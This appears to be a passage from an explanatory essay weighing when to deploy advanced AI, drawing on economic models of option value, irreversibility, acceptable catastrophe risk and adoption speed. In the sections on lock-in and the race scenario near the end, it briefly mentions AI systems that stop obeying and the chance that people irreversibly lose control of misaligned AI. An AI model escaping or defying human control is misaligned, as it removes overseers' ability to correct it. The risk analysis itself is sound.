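Waiting can also help if it gives people time to protect themselves. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) mention new laws, vaccines and AI safety research as measures that take time to develop. In the fourth row of the table, nobody learns whether the system is safe, but safety work during the delay cuts the chance of harm from 30 to 20 percent, which is enough to make waiting better. Koh and Sanguanmoo also warn that people learn some things about a technology only by using it more widely, so a government that completely blocks a system's use may learn little by waiting.

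The last row shows that deploying now can be better than waiting, even if waiting would reveal the whole truth. This happens once delay destroys more than about 64 percent of the value, because the remaining 36 percent of 70 is only about 25. A delay could destroy that much if, for example, most of the people a treatment could save would die before it arrived.

All these numbers are invented, and there are few estimates of real option values. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, also described in the chapter, people valued the chance to learn more for a year before committing themselves at more than three quarters of what they would pay for the improvement.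 Option value can therefore change an estimate slightly or account for most of it, depending on the case.

### When expected learning does not favour caution

In the worked example, the government either deploys the system or doesn't. Many decisions are instead about how much of something to use, and in those cases the prospect of better information can be a reason for less caution now.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a product that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on how much people consume in total, and scientists will know more about it later. Expecting to learn more has two opposite effects. People may consume more now because they can wait to cut back until they know whether they need to. But they also expect to take larger risks later, when they can adjust their consumption to what scientists find, so they may consume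 less now to prepare for those risks.

The stronger effect depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier and colleagues find that expected learning leads to more caution now only if *prudence*, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as ordinary dislike of risk. Economists often describe preferences with a number γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. At a consumption level c, dislike of risk is then γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c. The condition becomes

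(γ + 1)/c > 2γ/c,

which simplifies to γ < 1. If γ is exactly 1, doubling someone's income does them the same amount of good whether they are rich or poor. The condition therefore requires that doubling a rich person's income does more good than doubling a poor person's, which many people would doubt. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". They also find that the result is basically the same whether or not past consumption is irreversible.

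In 1980, Larry Epstein worked out a general mathematical condition for when the prospect of learning should make people act more cautiously. This condition doesn't always hold, and it often gives no clear answer for harms that accumulate. Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* (2012) that the case for extra caution whenever people expect to learn more has "a weak economic basis".

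These exceptions matter most for harms that build up gradually and people can limit later. Suppose an AI tutor might slowly weaken children's ability to concentrate, and researchers expect good evidence within two years. Schools could reasonably keep using it in the meantime if they could cut back sharply afterwards and the children would recover. The exceptions give much less reason to risk a single deployment that could cause a permanent catastrophe, because no later cutback could make up for it.

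### Permanent losses on both sides

Precautions can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein notes that efforts to burn less fossil fuel may lead countries to rely more on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Companies may also be unable to recover the money they spend on cutting emissions. He concludes that regulators often face more than one kind of irreversible loss.

Delaying AI can also cause irreversible losses. If AI would have cured a disease, the people who die of it during the delay are gone for good, just like people who die because somebody released a dangerous system. It would be a mistake to give extra weight for irreversibility only to the deaths caused by the dangerous system.

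Deaths during a delay are as permanent as deaths in a catastrophe, but a government that learns the delay was a mistake can end it and prevent further deaths. If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the mistake.

That advantage shrinks as the delay gets longer. Suppose each period of waiting in the worked example removes a tenth of the remaining value, and the decision-maker learns the truth only at the end. Waiting nine periods is worth about 27, slightly more than deploying at the start. Waiting ten is worth about 24, so the delay loses more value than the knowledge adds.

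Even when both options carry irreversible losses, one loss may be larger or more likely than the other. Sunstein thinks the permanent damage from climate change justifies the irreversible cost of reducing emissions. People making decisions about AI also have to compare the losses, rather than stop once they find a permanent one.

### Would people survive a collapse?

Human extinction is permanent, but the collapse of civilization might not be if enough people survived and their descendants could rebuild.

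In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as power, industrial farming and effective government, for more than six months. She considers three catastrophes that might cause one. The mildest kills half the world's population but leaves buildings and the climate intact, and she thinks it exceedingly unlikely that extinction would follow. The second kills 90 percent, destroys much of the infrastructure and severely cools the climate, and she still considers extinction very unlikely. The worst leaves only 800,000 survivors, and she considers extinction "fairly unlikely" even then, but is less sure.

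Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and all of them would have to fail. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. The result is very different if the survivors form a few large groups that are just as likely to fail. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance of extinction is about 45 percent, though Rodriguez doubts that groups so large would be so likely to die out.

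The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the groups fail independently, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a 5 percent chance of a further disaster that no group could survive, such as a disease that reaches them all, the chance of extinction is at least 5 percent however many groups there are. A war between survivors could also destroy groups that would otherwise have fed themselves.

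Food stocks might keep people alive for between a year and a decade while they learned to farm or fish. This isn't easy. More than a hundred men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and many of them could keep growing food without modern infrastructure. Rodriguez thinks extinction would become more likely than not only if the number of survivors fell to between 80,000 and 8,000. She describes her work as a first step, and nobody can test it against a real case.

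### Would they rebuild?

Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that survivors who had fallen back to hunting and gathering would need about 5,000 years to return to an industrial society, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The estimate allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop complex states and 500 to industrialize. The figure for complex states is based on the histories of 23 regions, but evidence for the other two stages is thinner.

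Jehn assumes good conditions at every stage. Complex states developed independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that they could do so again. Industrialization arguably began only once, in Britain, and it may be harder to repeat because people have already mined much of the easily accessible coal. But survivors could melt down metal from the ruins instead of mining and refining ore.

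Survivors might also save time by copying what they found. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 percent in 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed. Jehn thinks survivors would lack this advantage because no industrial countries would be left to learn from. But books and broken machines could provide some of the same knowledge, so the 5,000-year estimate may be too pessimistic if survivors can still understand them.

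William MacAskill thinks civilization could recover even from a major setback under certain conditions, such as having enough accessible fossil fuel. But he considers the risk that civilization will end this century far too high. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on the subject for *How Worlds Collapse*, is also fairly optimistic. In a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video about MacAskill's argument, he calls both extinction through collapse and collapse without recovery unlikely.

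Persson and Savulescu are more doubtful. They argue that survivors would probably fight over scarce resources, which could undo any recovery. They add that even a successful recovery might be too weak or too short to make up for the suffering before it. This second point is about value, so evidence that people would rebuild can't refute it.

Recovery from a worldwide collapse would require enough survivors in different places, a climate in which crops grow, a source of energy, useful records and long periods of peace, all at the same time. Bombed cities had most of these and also received outside help, which nobody could provide after a worldwide collapse. Optimists have stronger arguments that people would survive than that they would rebuild industry.

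Whether a collapse lasting 5,000 years counts as irreversible depends on how much the distant future matters. Nobody alive today would see the recovery. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, about 95 percent of the weight of a permanent loss falls in the first century, so recovering after 5,000 years is hardly better than never recovering. But for someone who doesn't discount and expects humanity to last another million years, 5,000 years is only half a percent of the future, which is a reason to treat extinction as far worse than even a very long collapse.

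### Permanent loss without destruction

People could also lose a good future without any collapse, through *lock-in*, an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. MacAskill thinks values are often open to change at first and rigid later. Early Christian communities, for example, could have adopted various attitudes to infanticide, but the one they settled on lasted well over a thousand years. If the dominant values of the eighteenth century had been locked in everywhere, slavery would still be legal.

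Past rulers struggled to make their systems permanent because they died, their successors had other ideas, and soldiers sometimes refused to obey. AI might remove some of these limits. A government could use it to watch the whole population, and armed machines might carry out orders that soldiers would refuse. Software could keep applying the founders' rules unchanged long after they died. Such a state could be rich and orderly, with its cities intact, and still deny its people any chance to change how they live.

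The hazard rate gives a way to express how much AI would have to change. If empires last 298 years on average, as in Ciliberti's sample, and their risk of ending doesn't rise with age, the chance that one lasts a thousand years is

exp(−1000/298) ≈ 3.5 percent.

If AI reduced that risk to a hundredth of its historical level, the chance would be about 97 percent. Nobody knows whether AI could do this. Rulers might still quarrel, rival states might intervene, and the AI systems that enforced the order might fail or stop obeying. But even a bad order that eventually ended would be an irreversible loss for everyone who lived and died under it.

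Efforts to prevent lock-in have a similar problem. MacAskill describes a paradox in which people have to lock in some institutions, such as tolerance of different views, to stop anyone from locking in everything else. Persson and Savulescu reply that tolerance also lets intolerant groups grow, and that one of them might eventually win. Measures against other catastrophes can also make lock-in more likely. A world government with enough surveillance to stop every dangerous use of AI might also be able to stop every attempt to replace that government.

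### Why permanence matters more than speed

Collapse and lock-in can be permanent even if they happen slowly. In the worked example, the loss from the harmful system is 150 whether the damage takes a day or thirty years, as long as nobody can stop or undo it, so waiting is better at either speed. If people can quickly repair the damage at a loss of 20, deploying now is better, even if the damage takes only a day.

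Speed does matter if people could stop a slower harm partway through. Suppose the damage builds up gradually, and the government notices and shuts the system down after a tenth of the damage has happened. A harmful system then causes a loss of 15 instead of 150, and deploying now is worth 65.5, slightly more than waiting. If all the damage happened at once, deploying now would be worth only 25. A gradual harm is safer only if people would notice it and still have the power to act, which may not be true of gradual disempowerment or lock-in.

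Permanence should therefore account for most of the extra weight, but it shouldn't be counted twice. If the figure of 150 already includes every future year of a permanent loss, adding a further penalty for permanence would exaggerate the loss. The value of waiting is separate from the 150. It comes from the chance to avoid the loss altogether, and it disappears if people learn nothing and build no protection while they wait.

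## How much risk of catastrophe to accept

Waiting can reduce the risk of a permanent loss but is unlikely to remove it, so at some point people have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept for the benefits. Published limits and break-even points range from 0.001 percent per century to 97 percent. Most of that range comes from disagreements about what people stand to lose and gain, and little of it from the speed of destruction.

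### What speed contributes

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 at once, and success would bring benefits of 30, also at once. If p is the chance of catastrophe, going ahead breaks even when

(1 − p) × 30 = p × 100,

which gives a p of about 23 percent. Now suppose the benefits arrive evenly over 30 years and people discount them at 3 percent a year. They are then worth only 19.6 today, and the break-even risk falls to about 16 percent.

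In this example, the tolerable risk is about seven percentage points lower because the benefits take 30 years to arrive and the catastrophe is immediate. The timing makes no difference to someone who doesn't discount the future. It also makes no difference if the catastrophe takes 30 years too, because discounting then shrinks the loss and the benefits by the same proportion.

The size of the loss matters much more. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even risk is below 3 percent even when the benefits arrive at once. Whether people can repair the damage also has a large effect. If the catastrophe does damage of 10 a year, the break-even risk is about 26 percent when people repair it after ten years and about 8 percent when they can never repair it.

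Speed matters more when it determines whether anyone can intervene. If people could stop a slow catastrophe after a tenth of the damage, the loss would be 10 instead of 100, and the break-even risk would be 75 percent.

A break-even risk is the most people should accept when they have no safer way to get the benefits. If they can easily reduce the risk, they should do so even when it is already far below that point. Waiting can also be better than going ahead at an otherwise tolerable risk, because of its option value.

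### Jones on growth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone for each year that people use it. People choose how long to use it. In his first model, all the growth and risk arrive immediately, so the result doesn't depend on destruction outpacing construction.

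Each further year of use adds 10 percent to everyone's consumption and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. This is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption (10 percent / 1 percent). For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

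How soon the ratio reaches 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption does the same amount of good. People should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, at a cumulative risk of 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33 percent. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a cumulative risk of about 4 percent. If γ is 3, the cumulative risk they should accept is about 2 percent.

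The limit falls so sharply because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, the average American's life scores 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a one in seven chance of death. In Jones's second model, the economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year without AI. People would get much of the benefit anyway, so infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7 percent.

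That second model also gives a rough check on how much speed matters. When γ is 2, the limit is 7.1 percent if AI brings infinite wealth at once and 4.9 percent if it brings 10 percent growth, a difference of only about two percentage points. When γ is close to 1, the difference is much larger, with the limit falling from 93 to 35 percent.

The answer also depends on who is choosing. In the first model, if the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the average American would choose not to use the AI at all. But with γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much would run it for about five years and accept a cumulative risk of about 10 percent, because extra income does them more good. They can't follow separate policies, because extinction would kill them both. Jones describes both yearly risks as "completely made up", so the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for setting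 a limit on risk.

Life extension affects the acceptable risk more than wealth does. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, Jones's limit rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with γ at 2. Extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer, but extra years of life are the same kind of benefit that a catastrophe would take away.

Most of this increase comes from longer life. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, and the death rate acts as a further discount. A steady stream of well-being worth 1 a year is therefore worth 1/0.02 = 50 without AI, where the death rate is 1 percent, and 1/0.015 ≈ 67 with AI, where it is 0.5 percent. That gain alone justifies accepting a risk of up to 25 percent.

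Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the maximum acceptable risk. Without life extension, the maximum approaches zero as the discount rate falls, because more is at stake. It can exceed 90 percent if people live longer, because every later generation would live longer too, but that figure assumes that lower death rates make the population grow faster forever. In Jones's simpler example, with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

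A risk below these limits can still be worth spending a lot of money to reduce. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent.

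Averaged over 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share was 8.1 percent. In a third of them it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly worked. Nobody has measured how much safety a given sum would buy, so the exact share means little. But even without counting future generations, the calculation usually supports spending at least 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They warn that arguments based on the far future would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

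### Bostrom's surgery comparison

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches much higher figures by counting only people who are alive now. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die soon without it. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

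In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, their yearly risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the same calculation gives a limit of 33 percent.

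Bostrom has said it would be misleading to call 97 percent an acceptable risk. The figure is only the point at which launching stops raising average life expectancy. The simple model leaves out much that people care about, though his later versions add some of it.

Discounting future years at 3 percent lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97 to 44 percent. With a yearly death rate m, a person's remaining life is then worth 1/(m + 0.03), which is about 18 without superintelligence and 33 with it. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72 percent. The limit falls if extra years become less valuable as life gets longer. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

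The prospect of safer AI usually lowers the accepted risk further. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models this effect with a 3 percent discount rate. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 11.3 years, when the risk has fallen to about 15 percent. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best time is after about four years, when the risk is only 3 percent. If safety never improves, launching is better than never launching at a risk of 20 percent, but not at 50 percent.

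People's interests also conflict in ways an average doesn't show. With the same discounting, someone who expects to live another 8 years could gain from a launch at a risk of up to 80 percent, while the limit for a child who expects another 75 years is 29 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. But that depends on who counts as worst off. If everyone deserves a normal lifespan before anyone gets a longer one, the child has the stronger claim.

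### Future people and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work emphasized. Bostrom openly says he is leaving them out and defers that perspective to later work. Häggström calls this statement a "deniability clause" and argues that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which perspective to publish first.

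A small change to the simple model shows how much depends on it. Suppose a living person values humanity's survival after their own death as much as F extra years of life, and humanity would enjoy the same future with or without superintelligence. Launching is then better for that person only if

(1 − x) × (1400 + F) > 40 + F.

The limit is 97 percent if F is zero, about 9 percent if F is 14,000, and about 1 percent if F is 140,000. A person can reject Bostrom's high figures without putting the far future above everything else.

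Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He thinks few people, if asked, would accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, and people's first reactions to such a strange question may be unreliable. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that old people value living longer. It may also mean that they would be reluctant to risk the time they have.

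Another objection is that the simple model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. It therefore implies that killing 97 people in every 100 at random would be justified if it gave the other three 1,400 years each, since the average would be 0.03 × 1400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. The cases differ, because choosing victims is not the same as allowing a dangerous technology. But for anyone who cares about future generations, the gamble with everyone's life is even worse, because the random killing would leave survivors who could have children.

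The models also treat extinction as the worst outcome. If superintelligence could lock in an oppressive regime that people would find worse than death, the tolerable chance of failure would be lower.

Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. This would prevent a few companies from deciding for everyone, though a majority could still impose the risk on people who voted against it. Waiting imposes risks too, and people dying of diseases that AI might have cured may not have agreed to the delay.

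### When only survival counts

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival may still accept some risk from AI, because other things could also end civilization. Bostrom describes a simple model by Binder (2021) that weighs the one-time risk of launching superintelligence against the risk from other threats, which builds up while people wait. The model assumes a successful launch removes those other threats.

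Suppose safety work cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, and war, disease and other threats have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year. When the launch risk is 1 percent, another year of work reduces it by 0.1 percentage points, which just offsets the danger of waiting, so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If the other threats add up to 0.5 percent a year, the threshold is about 5 percent.

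Accepting a few percent risk of catastrophe can therefore be rational even for someone who values the far future above all else. But a government that feared a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a risk of about 9 percent to launch transformative AI, and the rest of the world would share that risk.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies similar reasoning to technology in general. Suppose society has to pass through ten levels of technology before reaching safety, and each has a hazard rate of 1 percent a year. If society spends two years at each level, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent. If it spends one year at each, the chance is 9.5 percent. If it stopped at any of these levels forever, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

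They also argue that richer societies will pay more for safety. Growth could therefore raise the hazard rate at first, as dangerous technologies appear, and lower it later, as people become willing to give up some consumption for protection. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

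This argument applies only to state hazard, which builds up over time. Moving faster doesn't reduce step hazard, which comes with each advance, and may raise it if haste makes each advance more dangerous. The argument also assumes that protection speeds up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a pace independent of technology, and accelerating technology makes survival impossible where it had been possible. Their conclusion is therefore weakest where people's response time is hardest to shorten.

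Hendrycks and colleagues ask for a much lower limit, under 0.001 percent per century. For the expected loss to equal the benefits at that level of risk, the loss would have to be about 100,000 times as large as the benefits. Someone who expects humanity to have a very long future could accept that ratio. The limit would also make sense if developers could meet it without losing much of the benefit.

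But meeting this limit could take a long time. If the risk starts at 10 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, reaching 0.001 percent takes about 87 years, by which time most people alive today will have died. If other threats carry a 0.1 percent risk of ending humanity each year, as Binder assumes, the risk from them over that period would be about 8 percent. The limit is easier to defend if safety work can move much faster or if the other threats are smaller.

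### Moral and factual disagreements

The table compares the positions. Its figures are not all recommendations, and some depend on the invented numbers used above.

| Position | Whose welfare counts | Time horizon | Value of further gains | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 1 | Present and future people | Indefinite, discounted | Each doubling of consumption does equal good | About 33% |
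| Jones, γ = 2 or 3 | Present and future people | Indefinite, discounted | Falls quickly towards a ceiling | 2–5%, or 27–29% if AI halves the death rate |
| Bostrom, simple model | People alive now | Their lifetimes, undiscounted | Each extra year counts equally | Break-even at 97% |
| Bostrom, 3% discounting | People alive now | Their lifetimes, discounted | Later years count less | Break-even at 44%, or launch at 15% if safety improves by a tenth a year |
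| Binder | Humanity as a whole | Indefinite | Only survival counts | About 1–5% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Humanity as a whole | Per century | Does not change the limit | Under 0.001% |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Humanity as a whole | Indefinite | Greater wealth pays for more safety | No figure; they seek the growth rate with the least risk |

Two people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether future generations count, whether to discount their welfare, and whether anyone may gamble with other people's lives without consent. The value of γ is partly factual, because economists can observe how much risk people accept for higher pay. But those people are risking their own deaths, and whether their choices should guide a decision about everyone's death is a moral question. Jones acknowledges that many people would accept less risk of extinction than is optimal in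 his models.

Other disagreements are about facts. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With γ at 2, a risk of 10 percent is about twice Jones's limit if AI only makes people richer, but well below the limit if it also halves the death rate. Whether that risk is acceptable therefore depends on whether AI would halve the death rate, which nobody has shown. It also depends on whether medicine could do so without superintelligence, since people could then wait longer before taking the risk.

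The length of humanity's future is partly a factual question too. If the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent per century, humanity will last only about five more centuries on average, so surviving this century secures much less than a million-year future. The strictest limits are easier to justify if the danger is temporary.

A speed asymmetry could change the decision whether to launch when the estimated risk is close to the highest acceptable level. Bostrom's models assume that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence succeeds. If trials and manufacturing instead delayed the new treatments by 20 years, while a failed launch still killed everyone at once, the break-even risk would fall from 44 to 21 percent with 3 percent discounting. Someone who puts the risk at 30 percent should then refuse to launch. Without discounting, the break-even risk would fall only from 97 to 95 percent.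 Someone who holds Hendrycks and colleagues' limit would refuse at 30 percent however quickly the treatments arrived.

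## How fast to develop and deploy advanced AI

People who agree that a risk is acceptable can still disagree about how quickly to take it. An AI system may be safer in a year if people use the year to test it or prepare for it, but waiting also postpones its benefits. Economists who have modelled this choice give conflicting advice, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is dangerous.

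### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that speeds up economic growth but might turn out to have very harmful uses. It concludes that industries should adopt the technology slowly at first, because some may be unable to give it up after a disaster. Adoption should speed up later, because each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe.

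In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If μ is the initial chance and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, the chance that it is still to come after t quiet years is

μ exp(−λt) / (μ exp(−λt) + 1 − μ).

Suppose the probability that the new technology will cause a disaster starts at 20 percent (μ = 0.2), and that such a disaster would arrive at a rate of 5 percent a year (λ = 0.05). The probability then falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The disaster would cost an industry between one and five times its output, and half of the industries using the technology could not switch back to the old one. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the new one should take about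 40 years to reach every industry. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, it should take almost 60.

A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's power. At the paper's discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the present value is 500. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on the discount rate being barely above the growth rate. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, the result reverses, and faster growth is a reason to adopt more.

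A shorter wait can be justified if the danger would become apparent early. If the disaster would occur after two years on average instead of 20, a few years without one would be very reassuring. At 2.6 percent growth, full adoption in the same model then takes about 12 years instead of about 40.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. They argue that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) assumes instead that people discover harms by using the technology. That assumption generally favours faster adoption.

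Suppose an AI system is worth 100 a year if it is harmless and causes a net loss of 200 a year if it is harmful, and there is a 40 percent chance that it is harmful. Using it for one year has an expected value of

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

But if everyone uses it for that year, they find out whether it is harmless. They can then keep it only if it is, which makes the second year worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. Over the two years they expect to gain 40, so they should adopt it even though they expect a loss in the first year.

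Gans finds that caution returns if people can't abandon the system. Suppose the chance of harm is 30 percent, and the chance of discovering the harm in the first year equals x, the share of possible uses that people have adopted. Without discounting, the expected value over two years is

10 + 70x − 60x².

The value is highest, at about 30, when x is about 0.58. Adopting the system everywhere at once is worth 20, and waiting a year is worth 10. If people could abandon the system after discovering the harm, adopting it everywhere at once would be worth 80. In an earlier newspaper commentary, Gans (2024) therefore recommended finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible.

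Each assumption fits some harms better than others. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. But before releasing a model, a company can test whether it helps people make a pathogen, and the first real case might be a catastrophe. If a harm is complete before anyone can withdraw the system, adoption is irreversible in practice, even if switching the system off is easy. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for harms that are modest or slow.

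### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In practice, people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo include both kinds of learning in a model of a company that expands a technology and a regulator who may know less about it than the company does. The company can't reverse an expansion. It also bears less of the harm than society does, or receives more of the gain, so it tends to expand too fast.

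One recommendation is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a company may expand its use of a technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose itself, given what it knows, and revises it as evidence arrives. For example, it might allow an AI system that diagnoses patients into 100 hospitals this year and into 1,000 next year if no serious problems appear.

If the company knows no more than the regulator, it expands up to the cap, which is what the regulator would have done. If it privately discovers that the system makes dangerous mistakes, it may stop at 40 hospitals. Because the company undervalues the harm, a regulator with the same evidence would also have stopped, so stopping early is an improvement. The cap therefore guarantees society at least as good a result as the regulator could get by making every decision itself. No policy can guarantee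 more, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

A tax might work better in some cases, but its worst case could be worse than the adaptive speed limit's if the regulator misjudged what the company knew or wanted. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of the policies with the best guaranteed outcome, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would always have reason to keep, so it doesn't depend on promises the regulator might later want to break.

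The guarantee requires the company to lose something if the technology is harmful. This may not hold in Acemoglu and Lensman's example of disinformation made with AI, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A platform in that position would expand up to the cap whatever it knew. The model also has only one company, so no competitor can overtake it while it waits.

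### When slowing down adds danger

Slowing down advanced AI delays its benefits. It can also add to state hazard, the danger that builds up with time, without changing step hazard, the danger that comes with each advance.

Suppose a company advances through five levels of AI capability. Each advance adds 0.04 to the cumulative hazard, and each month spent at a level adds 0.01. If the company spends two months at each level, the cumulative hazard is

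5 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.3,

which is a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. If it spends six months at each level, the step hazard is still 0.2 but the state hazard rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The total is 0.5, or a 39 percent chance.

If safety research during the longer stay halves both kinds of hazard, the total falls to 0.25 and the chance of catastrophe to 22 percent. In this example, slowing down reduces the risk only if the extra time removes more than 40 percent of the hazard. A month spent at an early level should add less state hazard than a month spent at a late one, because more capable systems are probably more dangerous to operate.

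### A scenario with a deadline

Li Gan applies this reasoning to the last stage of a race to build very capable AI. The stage begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. By his numbers, a full-speed race through this stage takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. These numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

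A regulator in this scenario wants to keep the danger from each of three companies below about 1.6 percent a month. It also wants no advance delayed by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. The companies therefore have 18 + 12 = 30 months.

Without any safety research, the hazard from operating the final system alone would be 57 times the limit. Meeting the limit requires halving the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is about 57. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take just under three months, so the research would take at least 17.2 months. That meets the 30-month deadline if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57 percent as productive, no policy could meet both the limit and the deadline.

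Gan then looks for a policy that does meet both. For the first 12 months, each company puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't advance its models. It then follows the same development schedule as it would have at full speed, but a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research.

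This policy works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, mostly at the start, when they get no services for 30 months.

If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, it could choose a policy that starts with only 7.5 months of research. That policy also leaves an 8 percent risk but gives up less, at 4.1 percent of five-year services. It would therefore be valuable to have good evidence of how well safety research works before imposing a long delay.

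These figures rest on judgement, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's opinion that having outside assessors check each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He treats that reduction as the effect of one extra year of ordinary safety research. The starting figure of 75 percent is much higher than many other estimates. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent.

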